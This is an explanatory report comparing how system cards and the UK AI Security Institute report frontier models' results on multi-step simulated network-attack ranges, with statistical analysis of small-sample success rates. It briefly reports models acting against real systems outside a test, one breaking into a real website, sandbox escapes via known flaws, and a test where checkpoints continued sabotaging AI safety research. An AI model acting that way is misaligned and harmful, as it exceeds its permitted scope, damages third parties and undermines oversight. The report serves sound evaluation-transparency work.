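# How AI developers report outside testers' network-attack results in their system cards

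## What cyber ranges, external testers and system cards are

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests and the decision to release it. Some of those tests measure whether the model could break into computer networks. Developers run some of these network tests themselves and leave others to external testers, which are public bodies or companies that report back to the developer. The most demanding tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a set goal. Testers often publish their own accounts, so readers can have two descriptions of the same attempts.

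For example, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, that the model had solved a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic said that an expert would need over 10 hours for the attack and that no other frontier model had completed it. It did not name the simulation or the tester, or give the number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, named the simulation as The Last Ones in a post that month, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI put the expert's time at 20 hours and reported that the model had reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts.

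Anthropic did not name the institute, so the match between the two texts is an inference, though a safe one. In both, the model is the first to finish a simulated corporate attack, then fails on a second range that simulates industrial equipment. The card's figure of over 10 hours is consistent with the 20 hours in the other text, but someone who read only the card would picture a smaller job and would not know that the model failed more often than it succeeded.

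### How an attempt on a range runs

The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords or other credentials. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute's ranges begin after an attacker has gained initial access, so they don't test whether a model can break in from outside.

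From there the model must reach a protected internal database and copy sensitive data out of it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, list the kinds of work involved: scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines, and taking programs apart to see how they work. The designers divided this route into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Later steps depend on what earlier ones yield, such as a password or access to another machine, so a single obstacle can stall a whole attempt.

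During the attempt, a simple agent program runs the model in a loop without human steering. On each pass, the model reasons about the situation, issues a command and reads the output. It can use Kali Linux, a standard collection of security-testing software, and some more specialised tools. It is told whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress.

An attempt can continue until the model uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one.) For The Last Ones the cap is 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues count the model's input, output and intermediate reasoning towards it. No current model can process that much text at once, so the agent program periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview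 was still making progress as it approached the cap and expected it to get further with a larger budget. In that sense the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, since better conditions could raise it.

The 20 hours for a human expert is the institute's estimate, not a measured time, so it is best read as a rough indication of size.

Testers can score a range by counting end-to-end completions, the attempts in which the model reaches the final goal, or by averaging the number of steps completed over all attempts. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. If each completed run counts as 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, so the overall average combines full break-ins with attempts that stopped a little past halfway. Reporting a success rate (here 30%) also differs from reporting that some attempt succeeded, because a developer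 can write that a model "solved" a range after only one completed run.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, but a range with fewer steps isn't necessarily easier. The version of Mythos Preview that finished the 32-step attack could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the network, before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. In May 2026, AISI reported the first completions of Cooling Tower, by a newer checkpoint (another version of the model saved during training) that finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

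### Why testers moved beyond single exercises

Before ranges, evaluators usually tested models with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string (the "flag") by exploiting one or a few weaknesses. Security professionals have long trained on these exercises. In spring 2026, AISI's suite had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The institute built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The tasks cover skills such as breaking weak cryptography and analysing disguised malware.

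These tasks can be long, and the longest in the suite that AISI uses to track progress over time would take an expert 12 hours. But they leave out chaining, which means deciding which of 20 machines to look at, remembering a password from one that might open another, and recovering from a wrong turn. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute moved on from such tasks because public capture-the-flag challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ghanem wanted ranges with a variety of operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools. A year later, AISI still listed the absence of active defenders and defensive tooling among the ways its ranges are easier than real networks.

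Ranges have their own weakness, because a result can depend heavily on a single scenario. A suite of 95 exercises averages over many different problems, whereas The Last Ones is one problem that a model attempts five or ten times. A model that happens to be good at a particular obstacle in the middle of the chain will look much better than one that is not. A score of "3 of 10" is therefore limited evidence, since it comes from only ten attempts at one scenario.

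### The baseline of March 2026

The design of both ranges comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper by Linus Folkerts and colleagues that AISI and Irregular published together in March 2026. According to AISI's index of its work, Folkerts and colleagues ran seven language models on the two ranges. SpecterOps, an American security company, supplied much of the engineering. Its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes thanks from AISI for designing and building the ranges.

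At that date no model had finished either range. The best performer before Mythos Preview was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. AISI reported that it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens.

The institute tested some models more thoroughly than others, which a single chart of the results can obscure. By April the comparison covered nine models, and only the three newest (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) had ten runs each at the full token budget. Four others had five runs at that budget. The two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had at most 10 million tokens, a tenth of the full budget. These runs are enough to establish that newer models get further, but they give only weak support for small differences between models released around the same time.

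The baseline also became outdated quickly. By December 2026 AISI had moved on to a hardened target, meaning a system that is patched, well configured and defended, unlike the weak networks in most ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes this newer range, Zero Energy, as a simulated research company with no planted route for the attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and acknowledged in a statement in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

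### Who the testers are and who pays them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023 and is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). It gets access to many models before launch. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and older system cards use that name.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It too began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their earlier ones. The testing is voluntary, and the center had no permanent basis in law at that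 time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Unreleased models usually have no system card, so some of CAISI's results can't be compared with a developer's public account.

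Irregular is a private company founded in Israel in 2023. It traded as Pattern Labs until 2025, and system cards from before the change use the old name. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that it has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as government clients. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions annual revenue in the millions and presents OpenAI's citations of the company's work in system cards as a credential.

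The two government institutes are publicly funded. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors still have an incentive to please a customer whose business they want to keep.

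The testers are also not fully independent of one another. Irregular co-wrote the range paper with AISI and helped build AISI's exercises, and SpecterOps worked on both the early ranges and Zero Energy. If a card cites both AISI and Irregular, their findings may rest on shared ideas about what a realistic attack looks like.

### From test to publication

External testing starts with early access to a model. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies' safety practices. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. In a review of public information, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen found that developers had not disclosed how long testers had for many models. Even when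 developers did disclose a duration, access a week before launch did not mean a week of testing.

For cyber tests, the developer usually weakens or removes the model's safeguards, because testers can't measure the hacking skill of a model that refuses to attack. AISI also connects some of its tests to the open internet, reasoning that a real attacker would have access to it. AISI's *Incident Report* calls these conditions "deliberately permissive".

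They proved too permissive in July 2026. During a range test at AISI, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions against real systems outside the simulation. In a separate test at Irregular, a configuration error left an environment that was meant to be sealed connected to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both cases in August and promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and lowered safeguards with its testers. Irregular paused the affected evaluations.

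When testing ends, the testers report privately to the developer. The developer then writes the system card and decides how much of the testers' work to include, commonly a summary of a few sentences or paragraphs. The testers tend to publish their own findings at the same time or later. OpenAI's testers publish only after the company has reviewed and approved the text, which OpenAI says it does to protect confidential information and check the facts.

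Testing continues after a system card is published. AISI posted about Mythos Preview in April, then received a newer checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower. It published those results in May, so Anthropic's launch card could not have included them. A difference between a card and a tester's post therefore does not prove that the developer withheld something. Readers need to check the dates and model versions before concluding that.

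When both accounts cover the same runs, the developer's can still differ from the tester's in which findings it includes, the numbers it gives for them, and its caveats about what the test leaves open. The accounts can also differ in how much weight they give the outside result in the threshold verdict, which is the developer's decision on whether the model has reached a capability level named in its safety framework.

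## What Anthropic's cards keep and leave out

A selective summary is accurate in every sentence but can still mislead, because the writer's choice of facts changes what a reader concludes. It differs from silence, where a developer doesn't mention a test at all, and from an error, which is a false statement that the writer can correct. For example, a day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed two misspelled model names and removed a quotation it had credited to the wrong model.

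Every summary leaves things out, so an omission alone proves little. A fair test is whether adding the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusions. The test doesn't depend on the writer's motive, because haste and self-interest can lead to the same omission.

### Ten things a reader needs

A reader judging a cyber range result needs to know who ran the test and on which range, so they can look up the range's design and any other account of the test. The number of attempts and the success rate help show whether the model succeeds reliably or got lucky, and the steps completed show how far the failed attempts got. The reader also needs to know the test conditions, namely the token budget and the checkpoint tested. The time a human expert would need indicates the size of the task. Failures on other ranges and results for comparison models help the reader judge how significant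 a success is.

This checklist can apply to three texts: section 3.4 of the April card, AISI's post from the same month, and section 3.2.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

| Item | Anthropic, April card | AISI, April post | Anthropic, June card |
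|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Unnamed partners | AISI | AISI |
| Range | Described but not named | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, Doing Life |
| Attempts | Not given | 10 on The Last Ones | 10 on The Last Ones |
| Success rate | Not given | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 on The Last Ones |
| Steps completed | Not given | Average of 22 of 32 | At best 21 of 23 on Doing Life; 2 of 7 milestones on Cooling Tower |
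| Token budget | A limit of unstated size | 100 million | A limit of unstated size |
| Checkpoint | An early snapshot | Not given | Early checkpoints |
| Human time | Over 10 hours | 20 hours | Not given |
| Failures | An industrial range; a well-configured sandbox | Cooling Tower | Cooling Tower, Doing Life |
| Comparison models | No other model had finished | Eight others, with Opus 4.6 next at 16 steps | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |

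### The April card against AISI's post

Anthropic begins section 3.4 by saying that it shared a pre-release version of the model with "additional external partners". Elsewhere in the card, it does name some testers. It lists the research groups METR and Epoch AI in the section on automated AI research, and identifies Andon Labs as the company that tested the model's conduct in a simulated vending-machine business. It also says that government organizations took part in the testing, but doesn't name them.

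Anthropic's June card removed most of the remaining doubt about who the cyber tester was. In it, Anthropic quotes AISI's description of AISI's ranges, and two of the quoted sentences match the April text almost word for word. One lists typical weaknesses in the ranges, such as outdated software and reused credentials, and the other explains that an attacker must reach a defined end-state. The April section also uses the British spelling "defences", although Anthropic writes "defenses" elsewhere in the same chapter. So AISI probably drafted part of section 3.4 and may have helped decide what went into it.

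Anthropic lists three kinds of test: cyber ranges, capture-the-flag tasks, and attempts to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). It gives results for the ranges and sandboxes but not for the capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic opens the chapter by stating that the model had saturated nearly all the internal and external capability tests the company knew of, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at its expert-level tasks, which would have been useful to include in the card because it shows that those tasks still left some room for higher scores.

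Anthropic then lists two numbered findings that a reader without AISI's post could easily count as two successes. One is that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve one of the private ranges from end to end. The other is that it solved a corporate network simulation that no other frontier model had completed. AISI had two ranges at the time and reported that the model had finished one of them, so both findings almost certainly describe The Last Ones.

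The best-known omission is the success rate. One completed run is enough to show that the model can do the job at all, and "solved" is a fair word for that, but the rate matters a lot for judging what an attacker could expect. Suppose the attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success. An attacker who can start over freely then has about a 66% chance of at least one success in three tries (1 − 0.7³) and 83% in five, while an attacker whose first failure alerts the defenders has only a 30% chance. The rate itself is also uncertain when there are few attempts. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. A reader told only that the model "solved" the task can't make any of these estimates, and may well assume that it succeeds every time.

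Retellings of the result suggest that readers did come away with different pictures. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings, and a newsletter by Huang say only that the model completed the simulation. The news site ITPro, working from AISI's analysis, added that it did so in only three of ten attempts. These are anecdotes, but each writer passed on what the source contained.

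Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, did more with AISI's numbers. Bowley read 3 of 10 as a 70% failure rate and tried to work out what a success costs:

- AISI's earlier range paper put the best run by Opus 4.6, at 100 million tokens, at about $80.
- Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. Bowley added an allowance for heavier token use on the later steps and arrived at about $880 a run.
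- At 3 successes in 10, that makes roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success.
- A human expert at $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625, so Bowley judged the human to be cheaper.

The allowance for heavier use is doubtful because AISI capped both models at 100 million tokens, and the $80 was already the price of a run at that budget. Without the allowance, a run costs about $400 and a success about $1,300, which makes the model cheaper than the human. Readers can dispute this comparison only because AISI published a success rate.

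Bowley's figure for the human expert also depends on a 14-hour estimate, which Bowley attributes to AISI. At the 20 hours in AISI's post, however, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, and even Bowley's high estimate for the model would fall within that range.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI explains in these two texts why their estimates of expert time differ. Anthropic's "over 10 hours" is true whether the figure is 14 or 20. In its May post on the pace of progress, AISI discussed how its estimates of expert time for single exercises could be too high or too low, but it didn't discuss its estimates for the ranges.

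Anthropic left a condition out of AISI's conclusion, and the omission may matter more than the success rate. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network. Anthropic drew nearly the same conclusion without the condition about access, and wrote of "autonomous end-to-end cyber-attacks". Many readers would take that phrase to include breaking in, but the test can't support that reading because the model starts inside the network on The Last Ones.

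Anthropic also kept much of what the testers reported. It described the networks as weak, with no active defences, little monitoring and slow response, and noted that the ranges lack the defensive tools real companies have. It reported the failure on the industrial range and called the results a lower bound, but didn't say how large the token limit was.

The card includes two details that AISI's April post leaves out. Anthropic disclosed results from the sandbox tests, where the model was good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes but found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Anthropic also stated that the tester had an early snapshot of the model, while AISI wrote only of "Mythos Preview". Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, which went to Anthropic's partners. The partners therefore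 probably received a more capable model than the one in section 3.4, though Anthropic didn't say so explicitly.

### Does the failed range limit the improvement?

Anthropic ends section 3.4 by saying that Mythos Preview is a significant step up from earlier models, but that the size of the improvement is "bounded" by the model's inability to complete the industrial range within the token limit. AISI was more cautious about drawing conclusions from this failure, because the model had stalled in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower.

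Anthropic's sentence is defensible if it means only that the model could not yet finish every attack. That is true whatever stopped the model, since an attacker who can't get through the office network never reaches the plant. But Anthropic refers to the range by its industrial subject and doesn't mention where the model stopped. A reader will naturally conclude that the model isn't skilled enough to attack industrial equipment. The test provides no evidence for that because the model never reached the equipment, so the operator of a power station could be wrongly reassured.

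Even the modest version is in tension with the lower-bound statement just before it. If the model was still improving as it reached the token limit, a failure within that limit may reflect the size of the budget as much as the model's ability. The sentence is still true because it includes the words "within the token limit", but it therefore applies to only one budget, and Anthropic doesn't say what that budget was.

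The word "improvement" also implies a comparison between two models, and Anthropic gives no result for an older model on the industrial range. If Opus 4.6 had completed one step there and Mythos Preview four, the improvement would be large even though neither finished. Neither text gives step counts for Cooling Tower, so a reader can't put a limit on the difference.

The limit did not last long, since a newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower the following month. In June, Mythos 5 reached the industrial part of Cooling Tower and completed two milestones there, but AISI still drew "no strong conclusion" about its ability against industrial systems. The model in April had not got that far, so Anthropic had less reason to treat the failure as a limit than AISI had in June.

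### What changed in the June card

Anthropic gave AISI's capability tests of Mythos 5 a section under the institute's own name, with a two-sentence introduction followed by long quotations from AISI's conclusions. Of the ten items on the checklist, the April card covers four at least partly (checkpoint, human time, failures and comparison models), and the June card covers eight. Neither card gives the token budget, though there is a remark that a higher limit would probably help. Human time is the only item that the June card covers less well than the April card, because the text quoted from AISI has no estimate for any of the three ranges.

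The main results were these:

- On The Last Ones, Mythos 5 finished 6 of 10 attempts. AISI described this as matching Mythos Preview, which makes sense only against the newer checkpoint of that model and not against April's 3 of 10.
- On Cooling Tower it completed two of seven milestones and did not finish.
- On Doing Life, a new range, no model had reached the end. The furthest any had got was step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 got there more consistently than any other model.
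- On expert-level single exercises it performed about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5, which AISI called the strongest fully public model it had tested.

Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but has some basic protections. Every machine runs antivirus software, the designers have switched off outdated network protocols, and machines must sign their traffic cryptographically so that an attacker can't tamper with it. AISI took the result as further evidence that models can follow a planted attack path through a small network with baseline protections if nobody responds to the attack. That reading is slightly generous because no model had finished the range, although 21 of 23 steps is most of the path.

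AISI reports that Mythos 5 reached step 21 of Doing Life more consistently than Mythos Preview, but that Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Both can be true if Mythos 5's weaker attempts ended much earlier than Mythos Preview's. The card includes a best result and a ranking for this range, but AISI gives neither the averages nor the number of attempts. A reader would need the results of the individual attempts to tell whether that is what happened.

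In the quoted text, AISI judges that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security "where it has already gained access to the network", a condition that was missing in April. AISI adds that the model is given a starting point and an objective, so it doesn't have to choose a target. The section therefore makes clear that the model didn't break in from outside.

Anthropic also kept comparisons that are unfavorable to its new model, Mythos 5. It says Mythos 5 has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has evaluated, and its own tests support this. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit against the Firefox browser's code in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a software flaw into an attack, it averaged 10.75 of 16 points, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. But the early checkpoints of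 Mythos 5 that AISI tested had no such lead on its ranges, which involve longer attacks. They matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, averaged slightly fewer steps on Doing Life, and were clearly behind on Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is the most capable model it has evaluated on cyber tasks and that it scores modestly above Mythos Preview on skills like exploit development. Anthropic doesn't mention there that an outside tester found no clear gain on multi-step attacks. This is only mildly selective, since the full results are in the same document and Anthropic already calls the gain modest. But the document is more than 300 pages long, and many people read only the summary.

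The June quotation also matters more than its April counterpart because the June card appears to be the only public account of Mythos 5's range results. AISI's list of blog posts has no separate post on them, so a reader has no obvious place to look up the missing token budget. In April, a reader could fill the gaps in the card from the account AISI published a few days later.

The practice continued in July with Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which mentions AISI's range tests in its opening summary. The blogger onyxdigital writes in *It was in the system card* that the card also reproduces AISI's findings word for word, including the budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

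### Possible reasons for the omissions

There are several innocent explanations for why Anthropic didn't name AISI in the April card, and the June card makes them easier to weigh. AISI may have asked not to be named. Anthropic named some testers and not others in the April card, as one would expect if each tester decided for itself. In the June card, Anthropic likewise names Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE as testers of its safeguards, then describes one more partner without naming it. A request for anonymity would also explain why the April card doesn't name the range, The Last Ones. AISI had published the range in March, so its name would have identified the tester.

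Keeping the tester anonymous would not explain the missing numbers, because Anthropic published precise figures from unnamed testers elsewhere in the April card. One group tested whether the model would continue an attempt to sabotage AI safety research that was already under way. Anthropic reports that an early checkpoint did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that, in a test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. A result such as "3 of 10 attempts" would have revealed no more about the tester than those figures did.

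Anthropic may also have left the figures out because AISI was about to publish them, which would be reasonable. The card came out on 7 April, and AISI's post was out by 14 April, when Bowley responded to it. But the sabotage results count against this explanation too. AISI probably ran that test as well, since on 27 April, almost three weeks after Anthropic published the percentages, it published a post on whether models would sabotage safety research. If so, Anthropic published detailed figures from one AISI test before AISI did, but left them out for another test in the same card.

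AISI may also not have finished its ten attempts when it wrote its summary for Anthropic. Cards sometimes include unfinished work, as in June, when AISI described its findings on Fable 5's safeguards as interim results from a compressed testing window. An unfinished set of attempts would support "first model to solve" but not a reliable success rate. This would explain the missing rate and average better than anonymity does, but nothing in the April card indicates that it happened.

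Anthropic could have added the figures after publishing the card. On 8 April it revised the card to match the latest version of a report by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, but its list of changes for that day includes none to section 3.4.

Lack of space is the weakest explanation for the missing success rate, which would have added only four words. Anthropic reports the number of trials for its own tests in the same chapter, with ten per challenge on one benchmark and 250 in total on the Firefox test.

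Anthropic leaves out the success rate (3 of 10) and the starting access, which makes Mythos Preview look more dangerous than AISI found it. But it also writes "over 10 hours" where AISI wrote 20, and treats the industrial range as a limit, which makes the model look less dangerous. This inconsistency is some evidence against a deliberate slant.

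## Why a card and a tester give different numbers

A discrepancy is a pair of published figures that give different values for the same measure of the same model, such as success rates of 10% and 20% on the same range. An average of 22 steps and a success rate of 30% don't conflict, because they can both be true of one set of attempts.

The card's number may differ from the tester's because the tester received a different checkpoint, made further attempts, or changed the tasks or the scoring rule, or because someone copied a figure wrongly. Chance can also cause a difference, but only if some of the attempts are new, since recounting the same attempts by the same rule gives the same total.

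GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has three published success rates on The Last Ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, reports that the model finished one of AISI's ranges in 1 of 10 attempts. The card doesn't name the range, but the 32 steps and 20 expert hours it lists identify it as The Last Ones. AISI published its own post on 30 April, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) both give that post's figure as 2 of 10. In May, AISI reported 3 of 10.

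| Published | Source | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | AISI | Not covered | 3 of 10 | Not covered | 73% |
| 23 April | OpenAI | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10, as the highest result on record | 66.7% | Not given |
| 30 April | AISI, as reported by The Decoder | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 71.4% | 68.6% |
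| May | AISI | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not given | Not given |

AISI explained only one of these changes. It said that the May results for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint than the one in its earlier reporting. It gave no reason for the new GPT-5.5 figure, so any explanation of that change is an inference.

### Possible explanations for GPT-5.5

The total was ten attempts each time, so AISI did not just add new attempts to the old ones. It either ran a new set of ten and dropped the old one, replaced individual attempts (after a technical fault, for example), or recounted the same ten and found a completed run it had missed.

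The two numbers may also come from different checkpoints. OpenAI gave AISI one checkpoint that was representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI doesn't specify which one made the ten attempts. An attempt fails if the model refuses partway through, however skilled the model is, so switching checkpoints could raise the number of successful attempts without any gain in skill.

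There may even have been a third version. The Decoder's article on the May results, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, describes AISI's chart and labels OpenAI's curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber". A chart description is weak evidence, though, and AISI wrote only "GPT-5.5" in its text.

A change to the range itself is less likely. On 30 April AISI was still comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 from earlier that month, and the comparison would have been unfair if AISI had changed the range in between.

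The press misreported some results. Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that gives GPT-5.5 3 of 10 and Mythos Preview 2 of 10. Axios and The Decoder reported the reverse. AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview 3 of 10, so Ars Technica almost certainly swapped the two. Its wrong figure for GPT-5.5 happens to match the one AISI published in May, so someone who had read only Ars Technica would not have noticed any change.

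OpenAI could also have made a typing error, but that is a poor explanation for the range result. The expert-task figure rose in the same week, so OpenAI would have had to make two separate errors, each giving a figure that was too low. The card does contain at least one slip. In the original PDF, the section on AI self-improvement opens by stating that GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, did not meet the risk threshold, where OpenAI clearly meant GPT-5.5.

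The most likely explanation is that AISI made new attempts after sending OpenAI its results for the card, perhaps with a different checkpoint. This would explain why both figures changed between 23 and 30 April. It may also explain the further rise in May, though there is no second measure to check that against.

### What ten attempts can show

These differences would be unsurprising even if every attempt used the same model under the same conditions. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 20%, two separate sets of ten attempts would differ by two or more successes about 39% of the time, as 1 of 10 and 3 of 10 do.

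A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is when it comes from a small count. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates compatible with the result. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the true rate at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. For 1 success in 10, the upper limit p solves (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, which gives about 45%.

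| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Example on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31% | GPT-5.4 |
| 1 | 0–45% | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's card |
| 2 | 3–56% | GPT-5.5 in reports of AISI's April post |
| 3 | 7–65% | GPT-5.5 in May; Mythos Preview in April |
| 6 | 26–88% | Mythos Preview in May |

The intervals for 1, 2 and 3 successes overlap almost entirely. A reader can't safely combine the three GPT-5.5 figures without knowing which attempts each one covers. If they came from three separate sets of attempts with the same model, pooling them would give 6 successes in 30, a rate of 20% with an interval of about 8% to 39%. If AISI recounted the same ten attempts, pooling would count some of them three times.

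The differences would matter a lot if they were real. An attacker with three tries would have a 66% chance of at least one success if the true success rate were 30% per try, but a 27% chance if it were 10%.

The intervals assume that attempts are independent and that the model's chance of success is the same in each. They cover only chance variation between attempts on one range, not how the model would do on another network, which is probably the larger uncertainty for anyone judging the risk to real companies.

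### Ranking models by completed runs

OpenAI put GPT-5.5's 1 of 10 next to the highest recorded result, 3 of 10, so a reader could easily conclude that the best model was three times as reliable. A week later the ratio was 1.5, and in May it was 2. Although the order of the two models never changed, the data don't firmly establish even which one is more reliable.

Fisher's exact test is a common way to check such comparisons. It asks how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if the successes had landed at random among all twenty attempts. OpenAI uses it for other small rates: in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company applied it to changes in how often the model produces disallowed content, and treated a result below 10% as significant. On the range results, the test gives:

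- 58% for 1 of 10 against 3 of 10
- 100% for 2 of 10 against 3 of 10, because five successes can't split more evenly than that
- 37% for 3 of 10 against 6 of 10.

None of these comes close to OpenAI's cutoff. A model would need 8 of 10 to be distinguishable from one with 3 of 10 under that cutoff. It would need 9 of 10 under the stricter and more common cutoff of 5%.

A tester would need about 290 attempts per model to reliably tell a true completion rate of 20% from one of 30% (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). At roughly $400 a run for Mythos Preview, that is over $100,000 for one model on one range. It's reasonable for AISI to stop at ten attempts, as long as readers don't rank models on a difference of one or two completed runs.

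The average number of steps is a better guide because it scores each attempt out of 32 instead of as a pass or a fail. The two models were about level on this measure in April. The Decoder describes a chart from AISI's post in which both reach around 22 steps at the full token budget. OpenAI left step counts out of its card, so its readers saw only the noisier pass-or-fail results.

### What "did not complete" means

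OpenAI also reported that two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, did not complete the range. Zero successes leave a wide interval too, and its width depends on the number of attempts, which OpenAI didn't give for either model. AISI reported ten attempts at the full token budget for GPT-5.4 and five for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, and zero in five with a rate of up to 52%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time and all five 59% of the time. So the statement that GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete the range is true, but it is very weak evidence that the model couldn't. The number of steps it completed would be more informative, because a model that always stalls early is unlikely to finish on the next try.

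A single completed run is enough to show that a model can finish the range, while repeated failures only make a high success rate less plausible. GPT-5.4 finished 0 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 1 of 10. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, but GPT-5.5's one success shows that an OpenAI model can carry out the attack.

### The expert-task figures

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 66.7% ± 15.9% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Reports of AISI's post a week later gave 71.4% ± 8.0%. The second figure's higher rate and much narrower margin are both misleading.

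OpenAI's scores suggest that it used a set of 21 tasks. It reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and 90.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and 71.4%. These percentages match 14, 19, 11 and 15 out of 21. The margins also fit. For 19 tasks solved out of 21, one standard error, a basic measure of sampling uncertainty, is about 6.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 12.9 points, which is the margin that OpenAI printed.

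GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each of 21 tasks, for a total of 105. A rate of 66.7% is 70 successes and 71.4% is 75, so the two results differ by five successful attempts.

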